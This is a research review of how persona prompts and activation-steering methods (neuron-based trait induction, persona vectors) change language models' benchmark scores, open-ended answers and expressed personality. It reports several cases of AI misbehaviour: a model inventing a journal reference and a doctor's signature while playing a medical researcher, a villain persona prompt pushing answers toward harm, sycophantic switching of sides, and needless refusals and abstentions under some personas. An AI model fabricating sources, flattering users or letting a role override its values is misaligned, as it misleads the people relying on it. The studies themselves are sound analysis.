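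Hu and colleagues contrast these losses with gains on what they call alignment tasks, where the aim is to match people's preferences or avoid harm. In the clearest case, a long safety-monitor persona raised the share of attacks that a model refused on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%, though the sample was only 79 prompts, so the gain amounts to 14 more refusals. Refusing is correct on that test but would be wrong on a maths test, so the same change in willingness to answer can look like a gain in safety or a loss in ability. Ji and colleagues found a similar trade-off between strengths and weaknesses in open-ended work.

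### Better labels without better reasons

A persona that improves a model's judgement should also help it identify the evidence for its answers. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues tested this in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), using 500 social media posts. Human annotators had labelled the posts normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that justified their labels. Three models labelled the same posts and listed the words that decided each label, both without a persona and with each of 21 personas defined by a single attribute, such as "female" or "Muslim".

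The effect on the labels depended on the model. Most personas moved Mistral Medium's labels closer to the annotators' than at baseline. Every persona moved Qwen3 32B's labels further away and hardly changed those of GPT-OSS 120B. No persona significantly improved the match between the words the model chose and those the annotators chose, and for Mistral and Qwen3 the match mostly got worse.

Mistral's labels may have improved because some personas raised its threshold for calling a post offensive or hateful. All three models exaggerated, calling normal posts offensive and offensive posts hateful, and 301 of the 500 posts were normal. Any persona that raises such a model's threshold will bring its labels closer to the annotators', even if the model is no better at telling the posts apart. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the personas that produced the best labels,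 including "male", "right-wing" and "not lonely", also exaggerated less.

In one example, the models read a post that apparently mocked white South Africans. The right-wing persona called it normal and the left-wing persona called it offensive. This difference reflects different standards for what counts as offensive, and the "right" answer is only the one most annotators gave.

Yang and colleagues could compare reasons only on the 199 posts that were not normal, because normal posts have no marked words. This weakens the comparison of labels with reasons, since a persona could improve the labels on normal posts, where there were no reasons to compare. On two less charged tasks, commonsense questions and the sentiment of film reviews, personas had very small effects on the labels.

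### How much of the loss came from declining to answer

Gupta and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether a persona lowers scores by making the model behave as the character supposedly would. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 19 demographic personas on 24 datasets. Accuracy with the physically disabled and religious personas was more than 35% lower than with the persona "a human". The human persona's prompt contained the same instruction to stay true to the role but did not significantly change accuracy compared with no persona, so the extra words alone don't explain the loss in this model.

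Abstentions made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious persona, 35% for the atheist persona, and less than 11% for personas defined by politics, race or gender. These errors include ones the model would have made without a persona, so the percentages don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from abstentions.

For a rough estimate, suppose the model gets 65% of questions right without a persona and never abstains. A relative fall of 35% lowers its accuracy to about 42%, a loss of 23 points. With the physically disabled persona, it declines to answer about 34 questions in every 100. If those are of average difficulty, it would have got 22 of them right without the persona. Abstentions would therefore account for 22 of the 23 points lost, even though they are only 58% of the errors. The same calculation for the religious persona gives 18 of the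 23 points.

Even if abstentions are a small share of errors, they can account for much of a drop in accuracy. If a persona lowers accuracy from 65% to 58.5% and 11% of its errors are abstentions, those abstentions could account for almost half of the loss.

The calculation uses an assumed baseline and average difficulty, so it can't rule out worse reasoning. The gaps that remained on questions the model answered under both personas are more direct evidence. On college mathematics, for example, the Trump supporter persona's accuracy was 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona's. Abstentions can't have caused that gap, which is consistent with the model either reasoning worse in one role or playing a character who is bad at maths.

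However, this gap is weak evidence. The dataset has 99 questions, and the comparison used one wording of the persona and one run. It was also one of 120 comparisons between five pairs of personas on 24 datasets, so some large gaps would appear by chance.

The pattern also changed between models. On GPT-4-Turbo, only 5 of 12 personas differed significantly from the human persona overall. On the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, all 12 did, and the gaps were larger than on the June version that Gupta and colleagues mainly used. Since stereotypes shaped answers so differently in two releases of the same product, their effect probably depends on how the developer trained the model to behave in character.

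### Which findings leave room for an effect on reasoning

Several results clearly involve something other than reasoning. The abstentions that Gupta and colleagues counted come from the model staying in character, as do the extra refusals under the safety monitor. When any name raises a score, the added text is the cause, not the trait. Llama's 21.8% in social sciences probably reflects a problem with how the model chose answer letters. The better hate-speech labels seem to come from a change in strictness, though the evidence for that is indirect.

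The regressions are less informative because they measure only a role's total effect. Zheng and colleagues showed that this effect on factual questions is usually too small or too erratic to predict, and the average effects of education and specialisation were below one point per level. But a total near zero could still include effects that cancel out. For example, a role could improve the model's working but also make it more hesitant.

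Personas may have affected reasoning in three cases: the gains on AQuA and SVAMP, the wrong answers models gave under demographic personas when they didn't decline the question, and Mistral's worse maths when given a mathematician persona. In each case the model wrote out its working and got a different share of answers right. The last two are losses, which are harder to interpret because a model deliberately playing a weak student would also produce wrong working.

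Wrong answers under demographic personas would be the easiest to investigate, because Gupta and colleagues released about 1.5 million model outputs. A reader could take questions that the model answered correctly as a human but wrongly as, for example, a Trump supporter, and find the first line where the working goes wrong. Some errors might be missing steps or misread answers. Mistakes in otherwise complete working would be better evidence that the persona affected the reasoning, especially if they were rarer with an irrelevant persona of the same length.

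## What persona prompts do to open-ended work

Tests with fixed answers miss most of what a role might add to a reply, because a well-argued answer scores the same as the correct letter alone. Open-ended requests can show these effects, and they provide the strongest evidence that persona prompts change more than style. Most of that evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested eight models. When a request included a role, the models usually gave deeper answers but broke explicit instructions more often.

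The requests came from logs of real users giving a chatbot a role and then a task. Ji and colleagues discarded tasks that depended on the role. They added the same one to three checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to each remaining request, both with and without the role. A language model playing the user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. Only the first turn isolates the effect of the role, because the simulated user's later messages depend on what the model has already written.

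A program checked the constraints. For each of the other qualities that mattered to a request, a language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions without seeing the role. The judge (Qwen3.5-397B) then applied the same questions to both replies. The share of questions a reply passed determined its score, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Expert depth covers things like priorities, trade-offs and edge cases. Procedural completeness means that a plan, table or program has all its necessary parts.

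| Model | Change in expert depth | Change in procedural completeness | Requests with every constraint met, without → with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
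| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

The largest Qwen model passed about 80% of the questions on depth with the role and 56% without it. Six of the eight models clearly improved in depth. Llama's gain isn't statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in depth, while its plans and documents became less complete.

The models met all the constraints on 75% to 89% of requests without the role, but on 52% to 60% with it. The narrower range suggests that the loss depends more on the requests than on the models, perhaps because some constraints are hard to reconcile with answering in role. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as required words, forbidden words and length, and less for those on titles and section labels.

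One user asked for a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and banned commas from the reply. Without a role, the model sent only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it failed because it added an explanation containing four commas, along with a note that the pattern itself had none, as instructed. The model could follow the instruction, since it had done so without the role, but the role changed what it prioritized.

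### Two requests in detail

Another user wanted a framework, with Python code, to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. One version of the request added "as a data scientist". Without those words, the model described a generic prediction pipeline and suggested simulating interventions such as early antibiotics. With them, it chose one technique to handle the rarity of sepsis in the data and another to show clinicians why the software had flagged a patient. It also warned that aggressive fluids, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a traumatic brain injury because the brain may swell. The expert-depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

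A warning about brain swelling adds content rather than changing the tone. One wouldn't expect a data scientist to know about it, so imitating the character can't be the whole explanation. Four words can't have taught the model neurology, so it must have had the knowledge already. But Ji and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often a role helps this much. Both versions also required exactly eight sentences. A reply that exceeds the limit has more room for detail, so some of the extra depth may come from the same replies that broke the constraints.

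A role can also determine whether the model does the task at all. When a user requested a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images, the model declined, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher" it wrote the case study, and in a later turn it supplied a journal reference and the signature of a doctor at a named hospital. Depth and procedural completeness both rose from 1 to 5, while the score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5 to 2.6. Gupta and colleagues saw the reverse in ChatGPT-3.5, where demographic personas made the model decline. In both cases, refusals make the averages harder to interpret. If 5% of the pairs were like this one, they alone would add 0.2 points to the average gain in depth.

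### Adjusting for length

Replies with a role were longer, and a longer reply has more room for both expertise and mistakes. Ji and colleagues adjusted the scores for length in the four Qwen models, where replies had grown the most. They first kept only the pairs in which the reply with the role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other. They also fitted a regression to the paired differences, which has the form

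Δs = a + b · log(L₁ / L₀)

where Δs is the change in score between the two replies to a request, L₁ is the length of the reply with the role, and L₀ is the length of the reply without it. The logarithm is zero when the lengths are equal, so *a* is the predicted change in score for two replies of the same length.

| Change in score, Qwen models | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression, at equal length |
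|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Procedural completeness | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

About a third of the gains in depth and completeness remain after the regression. This effect is much smaller than the headline figures, but verbosity can't explain it.

Unsupported specifics are statistics, citations, names and similar details that a reply asserts with no basis in the conversation. Nobody checked whether they were false. The role made them slightly more common in the Qwen models, but the difference disappears when comparing replies of equal length. The models probably included more of these details because their replies were longer, not because they were less careful.

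By contrast, adjusting for the length of the first reply makes almost no difference to the loss in instruction-following, so the models didn't break the constraints simply by writing more. Ji and colleagues pooled about 33,000 checks of single constraints from all eight models and estimated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of meeting a constraint with and without the role. It was 0.124 before the adjustment and 0.127 after. A ratio of 0.124 would turn odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% chance) into roughly even odds. The raw averages in the first table, 82% of requests without the role and 56% with it, imply a milder ratio of about 0.29, so the exact figure depends on the details of the regression.

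Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator, not a confound, because the role itself causes the longer replies. Adjusting for length could therefore understate the gain in depth. If a role leads the model to treat a request as serious professional work, that could make the reply both longer and deeper, and holding length fixed would remove part of a real effect. The adjusted gain could also be too high if the role adds formatting or jargon that the judge mistakes for expertise.

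### Who decides what counts as depth

The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the eight models being tested. To see whether it favoured its own replies, Ji and colleagues had three other models rescore 200 of the pairs it had scored, using the same questions.

| Effect of the role, by judge | Qwen3.5 397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
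| Procedural completeness | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

The gain in completeness largely persists across judges. The gain in depth nearly vanishes when Claude Opus is the judge, and even Qwen's figure for these pairs is far below its +0.96 on the full set. The effects on domain correctness and consistency across turns change sign from one judge to another, so the results don't settle whether a role helps or harms correctness, the measure closest to capability.

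Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing which reply came from the prompt with the role. On individual questions, they agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other: Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 to 0.70 between each person and the judge and 0.62 among the people. Their scores for expert depth correlated with the judge's at 0.84 to 0.89. Agreement was poor on tone and consistency of style, so Ji and colleagues drew no quantitative conclusions from those. Because the three people answered the same machine-written questions as the judge, their agreement shows that the judge applies the checklist much as people do, but not that the checklist measures expertise.

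In a smaller experiment, reported in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results for expert roles. They put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy hardly changed. Roles did slightly better than the plain prompt on requests for advice but worse on requests for an explanation. They concluded that a role mainly reshapes the response and doesn't broadly improve capability.

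Hu and colleagues found similarly mixed results on MT-Bench, where a long expert persona raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 on a 10-point scale and lowered scores for coding by the same amount. They attribute many of the gains to structure and tone that suit the judge. In one example, a writing persona added a subject line and a numbered list to an email asking for feedback on a report, and the score rose from 7 to 9. The second email was probably more useful, but the improvement isn't evidence that the model had become more capable.

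### Adopting a voice without the values

In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong persona also changes a model's decisions, measuring voice and values separately. Their "persona-adoption depth" score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model claims to be the character, including when someone tells it to stop. "Value drift", on the same scale, mostly measures how far the model moves towards harmful or misaligned answers. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, using prompts, examples in the conversation and, for GPT-4.1, fine-tuning.

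Most combinations scored high on identity adoption and low on value drift. For instance, after reading 32 examples of Voldemort's answers, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists, and its value drift was only 0.09. No combination showed changed values without an adopted identity.

Part of this gap comes from measuring drift towards harm. Curie was kind and law-abiding, so a model that adopted her values completely would still show almost none. Voldemort is the better test. When a system prompt told GPT-4.1 to speak in his voice and answer in character, adoption reached 0.99 and drift 0.64, so a prompt alone can change behaviour a great deal. When Berczi and colleagues cut the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort", adoption stayed high at 0.85 but drift fell to 0.18. Most of the change in values therefore depended on the instruction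 to answer in character rather than the name.

The adoption score also depended on the model. With a system prompt, it was 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.96 for Llama. Most combinations had only eight samples per question, and wording the questions less suggestively lowered some scores sharply. A second judge gave nearly the same results for the four versions of Voldemort it rescored.

### Self-descriptions that don't predict behaviour

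Personality questionnaires have the same weakness as asking a model who it is. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona and tested them for sycophancy. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. They then used a regression to measure how well the models' answers predicted whether the persona was in the prompt.

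The persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire answers. In one comparison, each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Some wordings of the persona affected sycophancy more, but the effect was still small. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the models' self-reports but not how many cards they turned over in a gambling game.

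Perhaps a questionnaire about broad traits shouldn't be expected to predict particular acts. In their follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that such traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the behaviour being tested. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy with an average correlation of 0.40, while Big Five scores predicted none of the three.

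In separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' apparent consistency about sycophancy had depended on their earlier answers being in the context. Kocielnik and colleagues then tried 30 detailed character descriptions as personas. These mostly made the self-reports more consistent across conversations, but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

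The gap between self-reports and behavior also appears without personas and for traits other than human personality traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about chatbots' habits, such as needless refusals and disclaimers. Across the 25 models, self-reports correlated with human ratings of the models' replies at only 0.09 on average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that self-reports predicted behavior poorly, even though its scenarios came directly from the self-report statements.

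A questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a persona has taken effect. The low-extraversion line in *BIG5-CHAT* lowered Llama's questionnaire score, but this shows little more than that the model would describe itself as an introvert.

### Unused ability or a different task

The prompt "as a data scientist" changes the substance of an answer, while "agreeable" barely changes a decision. One explanation is that a job title gives the model a lot of information about what good work looks like, including who will read it and how much detail they expect, whereas "agreeable" gives it very little about which side to take in a moral dilemma. The Voldemort prompts fit this explanation, since the model's values moved most when the prompt included an instruction that the character should govern every answer.

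The role may produce deeper answers by eliciting ability the default prompt leaves unused. The sepsis case supports this, because the model had the medical knowledge all along and didn't mention it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a model should ideally be competent without being told to act as an expert. By that standard, a role that helps has exposed a fault in the default. Hu and colleagues also found that in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and STEM, whatever its field. They attribute this to the longer context, which they think strengthens the chain of reasoning. If they are right, the personas did draw out unused ability, but by lengthening the context rather than by invoking expertise.

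Alternatively, the role may change how the model interprets the task. Someone who wants a regular expression may want only the pattern, while someone who asks an analyst for one may expect an explanation. On this interpretation, the plain reply was a reasonable answer to a different request. This accounts for the losses as well as the gains. A model that interprets the task as writing a professional report will add context and caveats, which make the reply somewhat less clear, and will sometimes exceed a word limit. It also explains why roles helped GPT-4o mini with advice but not with explanations.

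In either case the role hasn't given the model a new capability, since the model could already produce the deeper answer under the right conditions. The second reading fits more of the results, but Ji and colleagues didn't include the comparison that would separate the two. The requests with and without the role could both spell out what the answer should contain, such as the main trade-offs, the cases where the usual approach fails, and enough detail for a specialist to act on. If the gap closed, the role had mostly been a short way of saying what kind of answer to write, but if the role still added depth, a clearer idea of the task would be an unlikely explanation.

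## How a personality trait is induced by changing a model's activations

Steering removes the persona from the test prompt, but researchers usually still need a persona prompt beforehand to find the activations associated with a trait. In Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI), Deng and colleagues have the model answer questions in a persona and identify the neurons whose activations differ between the two poles of a trait. They then raise or suppress those activations while the model does a different task with no persona in its prompt. Chen and colleagues used NPTI for all ten of their steered conditions.

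### Finding the neurons

Deng and colleagues built a dataset of 180,000 items, about 36,000 for each of the Big Five traits. Each item pairs a personality description with a question about what the model would feel or do in a dilemma. ChatGPT wrote both, basing the descriptions on the narrower facets that psychologists list under each trait, such as friendliness and assertiveness for extraversion.

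The model answers these questions once with descriptions of the high pole and once with descriptions of the low pole. For each neuron, the researchers compute the share of generated tokens on which its activation is above zero, and subtract one share from the other:

δ = Pr(a > 0, high pole) − Pr(a > 0, low pole)

A neuron that is above zero on 60% of the tokens in extraverted replies and 35% of those in introverted ones has a δ of 0.25. Neurons with a δ above 0.10 count as high-pole neurons, those below −0.10 count as low-pole neurons, and the method ignores the rest. This selects around 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama 3 8B, so the method changes about 4.4% of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers).

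With a threshold below 10 points, the method selected more neurons, and the steered model expressed the trait more strongly but wrote less fluently. Deng and colleagues chose 10 points because fluency levelled off there. δ compares how often a neuron is active at each pole, but not how strongly. If a neuron is above zero equally often at both poles but takes much larger values in extraverted replies, its δ is zero and the method doesn't select it.

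### Raising one set and capping the other

To steer towards the high pole, the software replaces each activation a with a new value a′ on every token:

- high-pole neurons: a′ = a + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)
- low-pole neurons: a′ = min(0, a)
- all other neurons: a′ = a

γ sets the strength, and a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual activation, a value it exceeds on only 5% of tokens. The weight f gives a bigger push to neurons with a bigger difference between the poles:

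f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

For example, a high-pole neuron might have an original value of 0.3, a 95th percentile of 2.0 and a δ of 0.25. Its weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731. With γ at 1.4, the setting for Llama 3 8B, the software adds 1.4 × 2.0 × 0.731 = 2.05, which makes the new value about 2.35. If δ were 0.10, at the threshold, the weight would be 0.378 and the new value about 1.36. The software changes a low-pole neuron's value from 0.3 to 0 but leaves a value of −0.1 unchanged. To steer towards the low pole, it swaps the two sets of neurons.

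Deng and colleagues included the 95th percentile to keep the change within each neuron's upper bound, but it only partly does so. The 2.35 in the example is higher than the neuron's value on 95% of ordinary tokens. At this γ, the added amount alone is larger than a₉₅ whenever δ exceeds about 0.24. The neuron then takes an unusually high value on almost every token, including those in the middle of an equation.

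In these models, each layer multiplies a neuron's activation by a second number, computed from the same token, which can be positive or negative. Raising an activation from 0.3 to 2.35 therefore makes the neuron's contribution about eight times as large without changing its sign, so the method doesn't push the model's output in one fixed direction either.

Deng and colleagues changed neurons in all layers at once. Most of the neurons they selected were in the deeper layers, but when they changed only a few layers at a time, the middle layers affected personality most. A neuron's activity can evidently differ a lot between two characters without much affecting the personality the model expresses.

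Chen and colleagues describe the method with a shorter formula, h′ = h + α · h_ref for the neurons they raise, and define their baseline as α = 0. In the original formula, setting the strength to zero would still cap the opposing neurons, but they call the baseline standard inference, so they presumably switched off the capping too. They don't state the strength or the threshold they used.

### Adding a steering vector

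The main alternative adds a vector to the residual stream and leaves individual neurons alone. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others, a different group from the Chen and colleagues above, introduced a widely used version called persona vectors in 2025. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, applied it to short school answers in these steps:

1. Write five instructions that encourage a trait, such as humour, and five that encourage its opposite, such as seriousness.
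2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another model rate the replies, and discard any that score below 50 out of 100 for the intended trait or for coherence.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies, separately for each layer, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a vector for each layer:

v = mean(h, trait replies) − mean(h, opposite replies)

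At test time, the software adds αv to the residual stream at one layer. A negative α steers towards the opposite trait. Unlike NPTI, this method accounts for the size of the activations, and it adds the same vector to every token.

Researchers mostly steer at a layer near the middle of the model. Wu and Henriksson fixed the layer at about half of each model's depth. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) tried every layer of 14 models and found that steering Big Five traits generally worked best in the middle layers.

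Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, automated the choice of layer. They gave the model neutral prompts, applied a tiny push at each layer in turn, and chose the layer where the push changed the next token's probabilities most. Because any change in the probabilities counted, the chosen layer may not be the one where the push's effect is most specific to the trait.

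Steering that works well can push activations far outside the range of the activations used to compute the vector. Wu and Henriksson used α = 2 with the full difference between the two averages, so an activation that starts at the average for serious replies ends up beyond the average for humorous ones by the full distance between them. Blas and colleagues measure strength in units of half the distance between the averages, so a push of one unit from the midpoint reaches the trait's average. Their best setting for increasing openness in Gemma 3 12B was eight units.

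Steering strengths from different papers aren't comparable, because researchers build and apply their vectors differently. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) got gibberish from Llama 3.3 70B at any strength above 0.4, using vectors built by regression and applied at all layers. Researchers usually find the highest usable strength by checking fluency. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, used the highest strength at which the average fluency rating was at least 3.5 out of 5. Fluency checks detect broken sentences but can miss lost capability, since a model can make more arithmetic mistakes while still writing fluently.

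### Advantages over a persona prompt

The steered and unsteered models receive identical text, so differences in their output cannot come from irrelevant extra words, such as the mention of a favourite colour that shifted the output in some of the prompt experiments. The prompt also does not tell the model to answer as a particular character would. Each test item can serve as its own control. Researchers can also compare persona prompts item by item, but the two versions of each item then differ in wording.

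Researchers can also adjust steering gradually, raising α to see whether a test score falls as the trait gets stronger. A prompt can say "slightly introverted" or "very introverted", but the model may not treat these as steps on a scale. Blas and colleagues tested ten equally spaced steering strengths, from zero to the best setting. The relationship between steering strength and the strength of the intended trait was at least roughly linear (R² of 0.75 or more) in 96% of cases, and close to linear (0.95 or more) in 48%. They measured this on replies of at most 64 tokens, so it may not hold for long chains of reasoning.

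The researcher can change the trait partway through a reply. Blas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write an essay about *Finding Nemo* and switched to a vector for sadism in the middle. The essay then described Nemo's father, Marlin, as a manipulator who enjoyed the suffering of others. The vector changed the essay's claims about the film as well as its tone, so a persona induced without a prompt can still affect more than style or reasoning.

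Reversing the sign of a vector should in principle produce the opposite trait, which no prompt can guarantee, but in practice the effects of the two signs aren't always equal and opposite. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait expression rose steadily as positive strength increased, but that some traits responded unevenly to the two signs. When Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3 4B towards humour, the quality of its answers fell by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering towards seriousness also lowered it. NPTI's software raises the activations of a different set of neurons for each pole of a trait, rather than reversing a single change.

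Steering may also fail when the prompt already contains a persona. Frising and Balcells used steering to make Llama 3.3 70B choose more introverted statements about itself, but when the prompt described an extravert, changing the steering strength made no observable difference.

### How persona prompts determine which neurons change

Chen and colleagues say they chose NPTI to induce traits "without confounds from prompt engineering". That is true of the prompts in their tests, but NPTI selects which neurons to change by comparing replies to persona prompts. Anything that differs consistently between those replies can influence the selection, so the steering may still reflect confounds from the persona prompts.

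Openness is the most worrying example for a study of reasoning. Deng and colleagues list intellect as one of its facets. In the sample descriptions they give human annotators, a person high in openness has a "strong intellect", and a person low in openness finds abstract discussions "confusing or unnecessary". If the descriptions in the dataset resemble these, the low-openness neurons are partly those that are active when the model plays someone who struggles with abstract ideas. If raising these neurons' activations lowers scores on reasoning tests, the model could again be imitating a character's supposed limits, as it did when Gupta and colleagues gave it demographic personas, except that the instruction now comes through the choice of neurons.

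Steering a model toward one trait can also induce associated traits that nobody wrote into a description. *PERSONA* found that its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed in similar directions, and suggests that this comes from texts in which anxious people pay less attention. If a model steered to be nervous makes more errors, the steering may therefore have made it careless too. This is the failure of information equivalence that Dafoe and colleagues described, except that it occurs in the model's activations rather than in a reader's beliefs.

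Style can enter the selection in the same way. In one example, Deng and colleagues steered a model towards neuroticism and agreeableness and asked whether it would lend a friend some savings. Its answer began "Ugh, my mind is racing!", so the neurons evidently affected the style of the answer as well as adding worry. The threshold may even favour neurons linked to style, because a neuron has to differ on at least 10% of all tokens. A neuron that is active throughout hesitant or enthusiastic prose could easily qualify, while one that responds only to exclamation marks rarely would.

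Steering vectors easily capture the form of a response. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) lists bullet points, step-by-step writing, and formal and informal tone among the traits that were easiest to steer in both of its models. Step-by-step writing matters most for measuring capability. If introverted replies contain fewer explicit steps than extraverted ones, a vector built from the difference could make a model skip its working, which would lower its maths score even though the vector had nothing to do with maths.

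Blas and colleagues accidentally show how a method can find the wrong difference. For one type of vector, they asked the model whether a statement described it and filled in "Yes" or "No" as the reply. A simple classifier perfectly separated the activations for a trait from those for its opposite, which they attribute to the words "yes" and "no". But in open-ended tests, a vector built by subtracting the averages of these activations had the strongest effect in only 1.2% of comparisons, compared with 89.5% for one built the same way from the statements themselves.

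*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task where the right answer is either "entailment" or "contradiction". If most of a model's failures have the same right answer, subtracting the average activation for failures from the average for successes gives a vector that mostly represents a preference for one label. The paper suggests balancing successes and failures within each label.

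*Persona Non Grata* (2026) built its Big Five vectors from 200 pairs of sentences per trait, with the two sentences in each pair matched for length, topic and grammatical structure. This matching removes several of the differences that free-form replies would contain, but it can't remove all of them. For example, a cheerful tone is part of how a sentence shows extraversion.

Researchers can also leave the persona out of the prompt when they record the activations. Blas and colleagues had the model process short first-person statements under the neutral instruction "You are a person". But they generated the statements by prompting Llama 3.1 8B to portray, for instance, a neurotic person, so Llama's stereotypes could still shape the vector.

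A useful check for NPTI would be to repeat the neuron selection with instructions that mention only style, such as "answer briefly and hesitantly" against "answer at length and with confidence". If many of the neurons selected this way were also among those for introversion and extraversion, the researchers could steer only the remaining introversion and extraversion neurons and see whether the effect on test scores persisted.

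### What the trait scores validate

Chen and colleagues write that earlier work showed that NPTI "reliably induces psychometrically valid personality traits". The main evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who gave models about 90 new situational questions per trait and had ChatGPT rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each reply expressed the intended pole of the trait. They added the average ratings for the two poles, so the maximum score is 10. A model that replied the same way whichever pole was intended would score about 6, assuming that a reply rated 4 for extraversion would be rated 2 for introversion.

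In the comparison, the simple prompt named the trait with one adjective, and the detailed prompt contained a description by ChatGPT. These are averages over the five traits:

| Model | NPTI | Detailed prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.43 | 9.43 | 8.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.47 | 8.27 | 8.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.15 | 8.86 | 7.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.22 | 7.41 | 7.98 |

The scores show that steering can make a model express a trait at least as strongly as a persona prompt does. On Llama, the steered replies were also more consistent than those from either prompt. Five human judges ranked the replies from five methods. NPTI's average rank was 2.27, slightly better than the detailed prompt's 2.32 and well ahead of the simple prompt's 2.79. Such replies are better evidence than questionnaire answers. Frising and Balcells's vectors, for example, changed which statements the model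 chose about itself but hardly affected its open-ended answers.

The gap between NPTI and the simple prompt on Llama comes mostly from neuroticism, where they scored 9.92 and 7.18, and openness, where they scored 8.50 and 6.31. The simple prompts for openness used the adjectives "open" and "closed", which can also mean frank and reserved, so poor wording may explain part of the openness gap. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the simple prompt's single adjective worked about as well as NPTI.

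Some of the steered replies also differed in their decisions. Deng and colleagues describe a model that had to choose between a family trip and a new adventure activity. It kept to the family trip when a prompt described it as open and unconscientious, but cancelled the trip when NPTI steered it towards the same two traits. The researchers selected this single example, but it suggests that NPTI can change more than the tone.

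The scores are weaker support for psychometric validity, which Chen and colleagues needed to establish. It requires, among other things, that steering extraversion mainly changes extraversion. The judge rated each reply only for the intended trait, so it couldn't detect changes in the others. Such changes are likely, because Blas and colleagues found them with their own vectors. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait changed the most, but the other four changed with it, with an average absolute correlation of 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

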